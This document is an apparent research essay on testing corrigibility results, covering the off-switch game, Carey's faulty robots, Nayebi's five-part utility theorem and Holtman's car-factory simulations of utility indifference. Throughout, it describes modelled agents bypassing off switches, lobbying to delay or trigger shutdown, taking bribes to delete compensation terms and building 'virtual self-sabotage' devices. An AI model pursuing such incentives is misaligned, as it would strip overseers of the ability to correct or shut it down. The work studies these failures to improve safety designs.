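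People did better in other comparisons. Wang, Chen and colleagues could classify all but seven of 150 specifications by hand, while their tests left 30 unclassified. Misu and colleagues had two doctoral students rate 100 specifications. A combined score for accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones matched the students' joint verdict on 67. Most of the disagreements were over specifications that excluded valid inputs, which the score does not measure. Both studies used the human verdict as the standard, so neither could have shown cases where the tests corrected a human mistake.

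One result favours informal judgement. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared their method with HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons in ordinary language about what a program does and then decides whether it meets the requirement. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, HoarePrompt averaged 0.79 and the best formal method 0.27. The scoring put the formal method at a disadvantage, because it earned credit for rejecting a wrong program only if its specification was also faithful. Still, an author with a capable model would do well to ask it for objections to a property, and then write an agent to test each one.

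Unsafe agents are much scarcer than test cases for a program. Agarwal and colleagues had a median of 29 wrong outputs per problem, and the contestants' hacks exposed errors that the official tests had missed. The contestants had an incentive to find faults in other people's work, which someone checking their own theorem lacks, so it is probably best if someone else writes at least some of the unsafe agents.

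## Third check: dropping each assumption of the off-switch game

A theorem that passes the first two checks may still rest on an assumption that no operator can guarantee, such as a human who never makes mistakes. The third check is to weaken each assumption in turn and find the point where the agent's behaviour changes. If the assumption is a number, a program runs the model repeatedly with different values, which is called a parameter sweep. The off-switch game suits this check because its main theorem has a short proof and later papers have dropped most of its assumptions.

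### The game and its theorem

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human, and the human knows U. The robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U whether the robot or the human decides on it, and switching off is worth 0.

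A rational human allows the action only if U isn't negative. Waiting therefore gets the robot U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is never worse than its other options. Theorem 1 gives the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) ).

The first term is what waiting gains over switching off, and the second is what it gains over acting. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

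The agent gains from letting the human decide only if the human's choice depends on U. If the human allows the action at random, with probability r, waiting is worth only r times as much as acting. The human in the three-action button model presses with probability q whatever the agent does, so that agent gains nothing by waiting. The two models also differ in their actions. The off-switch game treats acting and bypassing the switch as a single action, while *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a separate shutdown variable to each act, so its robot can block or cause its own shutdown.

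### Varying the human and the robot's beliefs

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. Deferring to a rational human has an expected value of 9, because the human stops the action when it is bad.

If the human chooses the wrong option with probability e, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e, or 9 − 11e. The robot stops deferring once e exceeds 2/11, about 0.18.

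The threshold depends on how likely the robot thinks the bad case is:

| Robot's probability of the bad case | Acting | Deferring, if e = 0 | Robot stops deferring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | e = 0 |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 | e = 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 | e = 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 7 | e = 0.46 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | e = 0.33 |

In the last row, the robot switches itself off above the threshold instead of acting. In the first row, the robot has ruled out the bad case, so acting and deferring tie at 10 and any human error makes acting better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this as a corollary: if the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational. Even then, deferring is only one of two optimal choices, so the corollary does not determine which one the robot makes.

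An overconfident robot can earn less by acting than it would by deferring. Suppose the bad case has probability 0.1, but the robot believes the probability is 0.01, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot acts and earns 7 on average, although deferring would have earned 8.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with too much uncertainty, on the other hand, will be ineffective.

The kind of human error also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworked the game with an irrational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes this human as minimising utility, which it calls counterintuitive. The error rate e is also counterintuitive, because it makes a disastrous mistake as likely as a trivial one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so costly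 mistakes are rarer. With this human, the robot in the example keeps deferring until β reaches about 7.5. At that point the human blocks the good action 21% of the time but allows the bad one only 6% of the time.

Two more assumptions are easy to test in the same example. If asking the human reduces the robot's payoff by more than 2, the robot acts without asking. If the robot can bypass the switch and then find out for itself whether the action is good, without reducing its payoff, it also gets 9, so any human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it an important limitation that the human's decision is the only source of information about U in their game.

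### Carey's faulty robots

The theorem assumes that the robot reasons correctly about U, even if it is unsure of U. Carey dropped this assumption in a series of small games. The human's values depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows. A safe choice is worth 1. A risky choice is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot believe the risky choice is worth 2 or 54. The robot doesn't know that it might contain this error.

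A faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky choice whatever advice it gets about θ, so it always takes that choice. A fault and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05.

Carey then gave the human an off switch and asked, for each variation, whether any human strategy could achieve a positive average:

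| Robot and world | What a faulty robot does | Can the human come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | No |
| A programmer has hard-coded obedience | Shuts down | Yes, averaging at least 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but there is a way around the switch | Takes the way around | No |
| Hard-coded, with a large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, and so does a working robot | No, the average is 0 |
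| Hard-coded, with compensation for shutdown, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but avoiding the switch gains a little | Avoids the switch | No |

These results show that a single sign error is enough to remove the protection given by the off-switch theorem. They don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the robot has the correct beliefs about the human's values.

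Checking the robot's model against the human's behaviour does not always help. In one proposal, the robot obeys for a trial period, tests how well it predicts the human's choices, and acts independently only if it predicts them well. Carey describes a robot that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and treats them as a single action. It sees the human choose this single action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and from then on always performs the worse one, which means it never shuts down again if shutting down was the better action.

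### Does every method fail if someone implements it wrongly?

Designs differ in which implementation mistakes they survive, so a sign error can be a specific objection to the off-switch result even though any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. In Carey's games, the hard-coded robot and the robot that decides for itself have the same sign error with the same probability, but the hard-coded robot allows an average payoff of 0.9, while the other allows at best −1.05.

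The worked example gives a similar comparison. One robot calculates whether to defer, and the other always defers:

| Fault | Robot that calculates | Robot that always defers |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the human errs 5% of the time | Defers, 8.45 | 8.45 |
| Robot rules out the bad case, and the human errs 5% of the time | Acts, 7 | 8.45 |
| None, but the human errs 30% of the time | Acts, 7 | 5.7 |

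Always deferring is safer when the robot is wrong, while calculating is better when the human is wrong. The second row matters more than the third because an off switch exists mainly for cases where the robot is wrong.

A sign error does no harm in this example. The robot would think the action worth −10 with probability 0.9 and +20 with probability 0.1. It would still be unsure whether to act, so it would defer to a human it believed to be rational, and the human would decide correctly. Carey's robot ignores the human because its error makes the risky choice look best whatever θ is. An author testing a range of errors should therefore look for those that remove the robot's doubt about which option is best.

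Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small, verifiable module that overrides the rest of the system even if the system's reward function, beliefs or list of actions are wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. The games with a way around the switch show why this second requirement is hard to meet.

### Repeated games and private information

A later post, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, drops the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking the human loses no utility. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider class of games in which a robot and a human share a utility function that only the human knows.

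To drop the first assumption, the post considers a game of 100 rounds with two actions, one worth −1 and one worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut off. The robot would shut off if the game had only one round, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on and propose the other action, which could earn it up to 99. The post fixes this by adding a third reply, "wait", which the human can use to have the robot try something else. An instruction to shut off then means that no available action is worth taking.

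Longer plans are harder for the human to judge, so the error rate is likely to rise with the number of rounds. Asking about one small step at a time would keep errors down, but a household robot that asks before picking up each mug would be close to useless. The post also finds that its disobedient robots mostly pause or ask again and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected.

A commenter on the post argues that human irrationality is less of a problem than a wrong model of it, because a robot that knows exactly how the human errs can still learn from the human's replies. The commenter is right that such a robot can still be useful, but it won't necessarily obey. If it knows that the human always chooses the wrong option, it can earn 9 in the worked example by doing the opposite of what it is told.

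Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their File Deletion game, the human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code written for one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

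| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average with the same human responses is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant has nine policies and the human has four, so a program can check all 36 pairs, and this second pair is the only optimum. The assistant therefore bypasses its off switch half the time, even though both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

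Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. But between the extremes, giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or letting them communicate only a limited amount can make the assistant defer less often. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer, which raises the average in the File Deletion game to 2. An author who tested only the two extremes would miss the cases where giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less.

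### Nayebi's five utilities and the single-round theorem

Nayebi modified this game by letting the assistant send messages, and designed an agent that defers however unreliable the human is. Its utility is a weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅ of five parts, which Nayebi calls heads:

- U₁, deference, is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
- U₂, switch access, is a penalty for any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
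- U₃, truthfulness, is +1 if all the agent's messages are true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution, is a penalty for the average change in a set of auxiliary rewards, again compared with doing nothing.
- U₅ is the value of the task, which lies between −B and B.

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and must satisfy three inequalities, the weight gaps:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

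Here c_min is the smallest nonzero penalty that U₄ can give. Theorem 1 has five parts. In a one-round game, every optimal policy (1) waits, (2) keeps U₂ at 0, (3) tells the truth, (4) keeps U₄ at 0, and (5) does the task as well as possible subject to the first four.

The proof takes any policy that acts without approval with total probability P > 0 and replaces each such act with waiting. This gains at least P × (2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅), which is positive by the first inequality, so the original policy was not optimal. Similar replacements deal with lies and avoidable side effects.

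In the worked example B is 20. If |c_min| is 1, the weights 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy all three inequalities. Counting only deference and the task, waiting is worth 83 + 9 − 11e and acting is worth −83 + 7, so the agent waits at every error rate from 0 to 1 instead of only below 2/11. The human still loses from their own mistakes. At e = 0.5, waiting yields 3.5 on the task, whereas acting yields 7. In slides from January 2026, Nayebi also distinguishes the agent's deference, which does not depend on how the human behaves, from the benefit to the human, which does.

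The deference is largely built in, since U₁ rewards waiting directly. The rules of the game also shut the agent down whenever the human says so, so the model cannot represent an agent that waits, is told to shut down and keeps running.

The second part of the theorem changed meaning between versions of the paper. In the first version, from July 2025, the set of shutdown states includes, by definition, every state that follows when the agent waits and the human switches it off. The off switch therefore counts as working in every state, even one where someone has cut its wire, and U₂ is always 0. The published version, from February 2026, requires the agent to actually be off, so U₂ can detect a broken switch.

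With this better definition, a small model seems to break the theorem. Suppose the only task would cut the wire to the off switch, and the human approves everything. If the agent waits, it earns α₁ from the first head because the human approves, and −α₂ from the second because the wire is cut. If it switches itself off, it earns −α₁. The agent waits, and U₂ ends at −1 instead of 0. This assumes that the prediction in U₂ includes the effects of an approved action, which is the natural reading. The fourth part fails in the same way if the auxiliary rewards depend on the switch. The theorem needs a further assumption, that some truthful message always leads to an outcome with no penalty. That holds if the human would refuse after learning about the wire, since the agent then gains by mentioning it.

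### The theorem for many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds, to agents that create subagents with the same values, and to utilities learned with some error. The agent discounts each later round by a factor γ. The theorem bounds the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or causes a penalised side effect. It also bounds gradual loss of control and gives a condition under which the human benefits overall.

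The first bound is

Pr(failure) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where ε_ctrl measures how far the agent's planning falls short of optimal and ε_model is the largest error in its learned utility. C is the sum of 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) over three safety margins:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅

All three must exceed ε₀ = 2γB_max/(1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. This ensures that nothing in later rounds can outweigh a failure now.

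The weights from the worked example give margins of 1, 3 and 1, but ε₀ is 4,122 at γ = 0.9, the discount factor in Holtman's simulator. Changing the weights doesn't help much. Δ₃ is less than α₄, and raising α₄ also raises ε₀, because B_max includes three weights that are all larger than α₄. All three margins can exceed ε₀ only if γ < |c_min|/(9 + 2|c_min|), which is at most 1/11. With γ that low, an agent values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. The appendix to the first version gives a limit of 1/3, apparently because it adjusts each weight without accounting for the effect on the others.

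For larger γ, the appendix suggests clipping the rewards. If this means keeping each round's total between −M and M, a change in one round can gain at most 2M, and ε₀ becomes 2Mγ/(1 − γ), so the condition still fails whenever γ is at least 1/2.

A small γ also makes the last factor in the bound enormous. At γ = 0.05 and T = 10, it is about 539 billion, so the bound is informative only if the errors are smaller than about one part in a trillion.

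Loss of control is measured on a meter from 0, full human control, to 1. If no failure occurs, the chance that the meter ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). Because the meter stops at 1, only values of λ up to 1 are useful, so this bound is never below about 0.61, and for ten rounds it is at least 0.95. The proof also assumes that no move raises the expected loss of control more than doing nothing would, but none of the five heads has to include the meter. If the human approves an action that raises it by 0.2 every round, the meter reaches 1 after five rounds without any of the listed failures.

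For the human to benefit overall, Nayebi requires that g, the lowest expected task value in any safe history, be at least B. Since B is also the upper limit on task value, the condition holds only if g equals B, and the permitted error is then zero. This part of the theorem is nearly vacuous, although it looks repairable. The proof allows shutdown to be worth as much as B. If shutdown is always worth 0, g replaces g − B in the same argument, and the condition becomes reasonable.

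These calculations cover only what the theorem guarantees. An agent with the five heads might behave well at γ = 0.9, but someone would have to run it to find out.

### What a sweep would add

Nayebi proves that certain weights are sufficient for deference in one round. A sweep can show how much larger they are than necessary. In the worked example, with only deference and the task counted, any α₁ above 4.5α₅ makes the agent wait at every error rate, while the gaps led to a weight of 83. A sweep can also show what happens outside the assumptions, where the theorem gives no information:

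| Assumption | What to vary | What the runs would test |
|---|---|---|
| Any human, in Theorem 1 | Error rate, from 0 to 1 | Whether the agent always waits, and what this costs |
| Weight gaps | Each weight, above and below its limit | Where behaviour actually changes |
| Task value stays within B | Values far above B | When the task outweighs deference |
| No penalty is smaller than c_min | Side effects below that size | Whether the agent accepts many small harms |
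| A message without penalties exists | Approved tasks that damage the switch | Whether U₂ and U₄ stay at 0 |
| The reply "off" always works | Chance that shutdown fails | Whether an agent that waits also stops |
| Every message is true or false | True but incomplete messages | Whether the agent wins approval by omission |
| Margins exceed ε₀ | γ, from 0 to 0.99 | Whether deference survives when later rounds matter |
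| Fixed number of rounds | T, from 1 to 100 | How the actual failure rate compares with the bound |
| Planning is nearly optimal | Size of the planning errors | Which safety property fails first |
| Utility error is small in every history | One large error in a rare history | Whether the agent seeks that history out |
| Moves don't raise expected loss of control | Risk of approved actions | Whether the meter rises without a failure |
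| The human stops actions worse than shutdown | Chance of missing one | When the human starts to lose |
| Shutdown is worth at least 0 on average | Negative values | The same |
| Subagents inherit the five heads | Small changes to a copied weight | Whether subagents still defer |

The earlier weights can be used to test the limit on task value, again counting only deference and the task. If the human errs 5% of the time, the agent stops waiting once the good outcome, originally worth 10, is worth more than about 3,731. The sum is lexicographic (a higher head always takes priority) only while the task stays within its limits.

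The row on utility error matters because the abstract describes the heads as learned to a given mean-squared error, while the theorems limit the largest error in any history. An error of 100 in one history in a million adds only 0.01 to the mean-squared error, but an agent that maximises its utility may choose actions that lead to that history.

The assumption about the human matters because deference alone does not guarantee a benefit. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything, so the human loses 2 even though the agent defers perfectly.

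Sampling runs is a weaker check than Nayebi suggests. He defines an agent as safe over a limited number of steps if its chance of a violation is exactly zero, and argues that a quick randomised test can decide this. But the test in the appendix estimates that chance and returns "safe" if the estimate is below 1/4, so an agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would usually pass.

The proof of Theorem 3 has a gap that a sweep would be unlikely to expose. The appendix shows that replacing a bad act, which occurs with probability P, gains at least PΔ₁ − ε₀ before discounting, but then uses the larger value P(Δ₁ − ε₀). A proof assistant would reject this step. The author could repair it by noting that later rounds change only in runs where the agent would have acted badly, so the possible loss is Pε₀ rather than ε₀.

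## Utility indifference: what simulation and proof each found

In the off-switch game, the agent defers because it is unsure what the human wants. Utility indifference instead compensates the agent for a button press, so it does not depend on that uncertainty. Soares and colleagues showed on paper that their version of this compensation fails. Holtman later repaired much of it by developing a simulator, a mathematical model and proofs at the same time. His account of how several of the repairs came about gives some evidence about which errors each method finds.

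### The compensation formula

Let U_N be the agent's normal utility function and U_S one that rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues give the agent U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The first term adds the utility the agent would expect without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility with a press as without one, and will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

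In the three-action button model, an agent that works earns 12 if it keeps running and 2 if it stops, so the compensation is 10. If the agent receives 10 whenever it stops, working is worth 12 at every q, blocking is worth 11, and pressing is worth 1 + 10 = 11. The agent therefore works, whereas without compensation it would block the button at any q above 0.1. Working is better by 1, the reward the agent gives up in period 1 by blocking or pressing. If pressing didn't give up that reward, it would also be worth 12 and would tie with working.

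But the formula does not always give 10. At q = 1 an agent that works is certain to be stopped, so its expected utility "given no press" is zero divided by zero, and the programmer has to choose a value for it. If that value is 0, the compensation becomes 0 − 2 = −2, working is worth 2 − 2 = 0, and the agent blocks the button again. At q = 0.999 working is still worth 12, so a sweep that stopped just short of 1 would miss the problem. For the action of pressing, the expected utility given no press is undefined at every value of q, because pressing the button makes a press certain.

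Soares and colleagues found two other faults without running anything. One involves the small arm that presses the button if a coin lands tails. The other is that the agent won't give up any utility to keep its machines under control. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. Making the machinery obey shutdown commands would lose the agent 0.01 units, while machinery that ignored them would lose 1,000 units according to U_S after a press. If the agent builds machinery that ignores the commands, the formula raises its compensation by 1,000, so it does 0.01 better than if it had built machinery that obeys. They thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem with the arm, but expected the other fault to be harder to fix because it seems central to the way compensation works.

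### The car factory

Holtman tested compensation on an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, do nothing, or build nine petrol cars and use its remaining resources for lobbying. A petrol car earns 2 units until the people decide they want no more of them and press a button, after which each new one earns −2. An electric car always earns 1. The button changes the agent's goal instead of switching it off, but the agent has a similar reason to resist, since it can earn 20 units a step before the press and only 10 afterwards.

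If the agent doesn't interfere, the people press the button at the end of step 6. Each lobbying action moves the press by a number of steps that Holtman calls the agent's lobbying power. Without compensation, the optimal agent behaves as follows, where p stands for petrol cars, e for electric cars, > for lobbying to delay the press and # for the press itself:

```
power 0.0   pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee
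power 0.2   ppppp>p#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee
power 0.6   p>>>>>>>>>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeee
power 1.0   ppppp>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>p#
power 5.0   ppppp>pppp>pppp>pppp>pppp
```

The run at power 0.2 is easy to check by hand. With each lobbying action, the agent gives up a petrol car, worth 2 units, and gains an extra step of petrol production, worth 10 units more than a step of electric production. Stronger agents don't always lobby more. At power 0.6 the agent lobbies in 12 of the first 14 steps, while at power 5 it lobbies only four times and the people never press the button.

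A designer could remove the incentive to lobby by adjusting the rewards. At power 0.6, the agent stops lobbying if an electric car earns exactly 2 units after the press. If the car earns 1.5, the agent lobbies for a later press, and if it earns 2.5, for an earlier one. But the designer would have to find the right value before switching the agent on. If people chose the reward when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about that too. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) had introduced a solution in which the agent calculates its own compensation at the moment of the press.

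### Correcting the compensation

Holtman put the formula of Soares and colleagues into the simulator, mainly to check that it reproduced the failures they had predicted. The agent in the car factory predicts the future perfectly, so just before a button press it knows the press is coming, and its expected utility given no press is undefined. Holtman somewhat arbitrarily had the simulator use 0. At power 0.2, the agent then lobbied more than it had without any compensation, because it lost the value of its electric cars through the formula's second term and got nothing back through the first. Holtman notes that no other constant would have produced the right balance either.

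Dropping both conditions, "given no press" and "given a press", makes the formula well defined. With this change, the agent stopped lobbying at powers 0.2 and 0.5, but began to lobby for an earlier press at 1.0 and above.

This happened because the formula still starts its calculation one step before the press, so it counts the agent's last action again. If that action was lobbying, the agent built nine petrol cars, which are worth 18 units under the old rewards and −18 under the new ones. Subtracting the new value from the old gives an unwanted bonus of 36 units. If the agent built ten cars instead, the bonus is 40. The agent discounts later rewards, so it prefers to collect the bonus early, and it lobbies if one action can bring the press forward enough to make up for building one fewer car.

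Holtman's solution, which he found by trying different functions in the simulator, starts the calculation at the press itself:

f_c(x) = V(R_N, x) − V(R_S, x).

Here x is the state just after the people press the button, and R_N and R_S are the rewards that apply before and after the press. V(R_N, x) is what an agent that kept the old rewards would earn from then on, and V(R_S, x) is what an agent with the new rewards would earn. After a press at the end of step 6, 19 steps remain. With Holtman's discount factor of 0.9, petrol production over those steps is worth about 173 units and electric production about 86.5. The agent therefore receives 86.5 units of compensation, earns another 86.5 from electric cars, and ends up with the 173 it would have had without the press. At every lobbying power that Holtman reports for this test, from 0.2 to 5, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and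 then electric cars.

In the button model, this function gives a compensation of 10 after any press, including at q = 1, because a running agent earns 10 in period 2 and a stopped one earns 0. The function does not depend on how likely the press was.

Holtman also gave the agent a version of the coin toss. In step 3 it could build an arm at no cost and then take a gamble. If it won, it built 20 cars, and if it lost, it built none and the arm pressed the button. With the formula of Soares and colleagues, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was 0.3. With f_c it was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled only at better odds, so it no longer treated the arm as a way to avoid bad luck. But it still built the arm when it gambled, which goes against the third desideratum, so Holtman proposes making the arm expensive and offering the same gamble without it.

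In later comments online, Holtman explained the original mistake more simply, saying that Soares and colleagues had used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual. The conditional probability covers only cases where nobody presses the button, and there may be no such cases. The counterfactual is what would happen in the actual state if the agent kept its old rewards. Holtman also said that he no longer fully supported his 2019 view that the failure was partly due to keeping the reward function outside the modelled world. Soares and colleagues' own suggestion about counterfactual reasoning therefore looks like a good one, although a working formula was needed to show how much of the problem it would fix.

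### What an indifferent agent neglects

Before the button press, the corrected agent plans as if its rewards will never change. In one run, it could stop production for a step to build equipment that would double its petrol output. It did so even in step 6, just before the press, and never used the equipment.

More seriously, the agent has no reason to maintain anything it will need only after the press. Holtman added a process that would break the electric production line at step 10 unless the agent intervened in step 3, which meant building one fewer car. The agent without compensation intervened, but the agent with f_c did not, so it built electric cars for three steps after the press and then had nothing useful to do. None of the five desiderata rules this out, so Holtman added a sixth: the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators (the equipment it acts with)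 that it needs for shutdown to be at least minimally successful.

To meet it, he added a term, g_c, to the rewards before the press. This term subtracts 10,000 units whenever an agent with the new rewards could earn less than 5 units from the current state. The agent then gave up the car to save the electric line.

A reader objected online that this term gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Holtman replied that such an incentive would have shown up as lobbying in the simulation, and that the proof would have failed. A single run without lobbying would be weak evidence, but the definitions support him. The formula calculates the compensation from the old rewards with g_c already included, so the penalty counts equally whether or not anyone presses the button.

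The same term helps with subagents. Suppose the agent can build a second petrol line controlled by a subagent, and a subagent that obeys a stop signal costs the same as one that ignores it. With f_c alone, the agent is indifferent between the two. With g_c, it builds the line that stops, because an unstoppable line would lose 20 units a step after the press and trigger the penalty. If the agent receives only 90% of the compensation, it also builds the stoppable line, but it lobbies a little to delay the press.

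This does not protect against every subagent. The rewards after the press count only complete cars, and a subagent that builds only petrol engines never completes one, so none of Holtman's agents has a reason in the model to make such a subagent stoppable. Holtman expects that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of their subagents anyway, to give them new tasks, and he assumes this when he argues that his design meets the fourth desideratum.

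Compensation also fails to remove incentives from the normal rewards to press or disable the button. Holtman let the agent choose whether to press or disable it in step 3, and varied how that choice affected car production in that step. The three tied traces described earlier come from the case where production stayed the same. When pressing or disabling the button lowered production by 1%, the agent left it alone, and when doing so raised production by 1%, the agent always pressed or disabled it. Soares and colleagues and Armstrong had already noted this weakness, and the runs show that a 1% change in one step's production is enough to trigger it.

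Holtman's remedy is to make interference difficult. In one design, an operations centre regularly sends the agent signed messages that permit it to keep using its current rewards. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the second and third desiderata depend partly on security measures outside the theorem.

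### The constraint behind the proof

Holtman's formal result compares the actions of different agents. Before the press, the corrected agent acts exactly like one that has only the old rewards, including g_c. From the press onwards, it acts exactly like one that has only the new rewards. The proof works backwards in three stages:

1. After the press, the agent's rewards are the new rewards, so its choices are the same.
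2. At the press, the compensation is a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the next action, so it cannot change the choice. The agent's total expected utility is V(R_S) + V(R_N) − V(R_S), which equals V(R_N).
3. Before the press, every possible future in which a press occurs therefore has the value that it would have under the old rewards, so the agent chooses as if it will keep them.

These equations establish the first and fifth desiderata. The other four rest on the arguments about button security, subagents and the penalty term. In a reply to a critic, Holtman summarised the paper as proving that the agent meets all six desiderata under "certain well-defined boundary conditions". That is true only if those conditions include physical design measures and an expectation about how advanced agents will treat their subagents.

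Holtman states three constraints for the proof:

- C1: The agent always chooses an action that leaves its reward function unchanged.
- C2: A reward function gives the same values whichever reward function the agent itself contains.
- C3: The world responds to an action in the same way whichever reward function the agent contains.

C1 can fail because Holtman's model makes the reward function part of the world. In the simulator, the Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars to delete its compensation function. At power 0.6, the agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then resumes lobbying. Adding a penalty of 10,000 units for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to between 5,004 and 5,006 cars. But with a penalty that large, the agent may devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites, and someone could extort cars from it with a barely credible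 threat.

Holtman could not complete the proof without C3, which looks harmless because a car factory ought to work the same way whatever is in the agent's memory. He asked what would happen in a world where C3 failed, and then whether the agent could make it fail deliberately.

The agent can raise its compensation by building a device that reads its reward function and sabotages electric car production if it finds only R_S there. The device never acts in reality, because the real agent contains the full reward function R, which includes the old rewards, the new rewards and the compensation. But the compensation is calculated using a hypothetical agent that contains only R_S. In that hypothetical future, the device sabotages production, which lowers V(R_S) and raises the compensation.

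Suppose the device would halve electric production. After a press at the end of step 6, the imagined value of electric production falls from 86.5 to about 43.2, so the compensation rises to about 129.7. The real factory still earns 86.5 from electric cars, so the agent's total is about 216 instead of 173. The agent therefore has an incentive to get the button pressed.

Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. He gave the simulated agent an action that builds the device, and the agent took it at every lobbying power he reports. At power 0.6, it built petrol cars for two steps, built the device in step 3, and then lobbied for an earlier press. Earlier runs could not have shown this behaviour because the agent had no action for building a detector.

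The difference between the real agent and the imagined one also has a benefit. If the agent damaged the new rewards in its reward function, it would make worse choices after a press, but the formula would still subtract what an agent with undamaged rewards could earn, so the agent would bear the loss. Holtman uses this to prove that the agent has an incentive to protect those rewards, provided a press is possible and the altered agent would also be corrigible. This partly addresses the fault that Soares and colleagues thought would be difficult to fix. It doesn't cover the machinery in their example, which the agent can neglect without changing its reward function.

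Shielding the agent's computer and surrounding it with noise generators would make a detector hard to build. But an agent with a mistaken understanding of physics might believe that its detector works, which is enough to motivate it. Holtman preferred to change the calculation so that both imagined agents still contain the full reward function R in the revised function, f_cT. Although one acts on the old rewards and the other on the new ones, a device that reads the reward function finds the same thing in both cases and in reality.

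The revised proof no longer needs C2 or C3, but it still needs a version of C1. The evidence for the redesign is mostly mathematical. None of the paper's simulation runs uses f_cT, and Holtman omits two of the proofs because they resemble earlier ones.

### Meeting six desiderata and still lobbying

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaced the button with a terminal through which people can change the agent's rewards as often as they like, and the agent receives compensation for each change. In the original car factory, the agent never lobbied. Holtman then made the people slightly more realistic. If they change the rewards and the agent keeps building petrol cars, they conclude that something is broken, and after three steps they attack the factory and disable its petrol production.

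The agent switches to electric cars when the people change its rewards, so they never attack. But it still lobbies to delay the change if its lobbying power is between 0.4 and 0.8. Before the change, it plans as if it will keep its old rewards, in which case it would keep building petrol cars until the people attacked. Delaying the change also delays this imagined attack.

In the runs, the agent does not lobby before the change when its power is 0.3 or below, or 1.0 or above. At 1.0 and above, this is because the imagined agent can wait until after the change and then hold off the attack by lobbying, though the real agent never reaches that stage. Someone who tested only very weak and very strong agents would have concluded that the design was safe.

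The proofs remain correct. They show that the agent is indifferent to the change of rewards itself, but it may still care about how people react afterward. Holtman's revised 2019 paper calls this "lobbying for other reasons", which the six desiderata don't rule out. He was looking for ways to reduce the incentive to lobby, and was unsure whether anyone could eliminate it in every real case.

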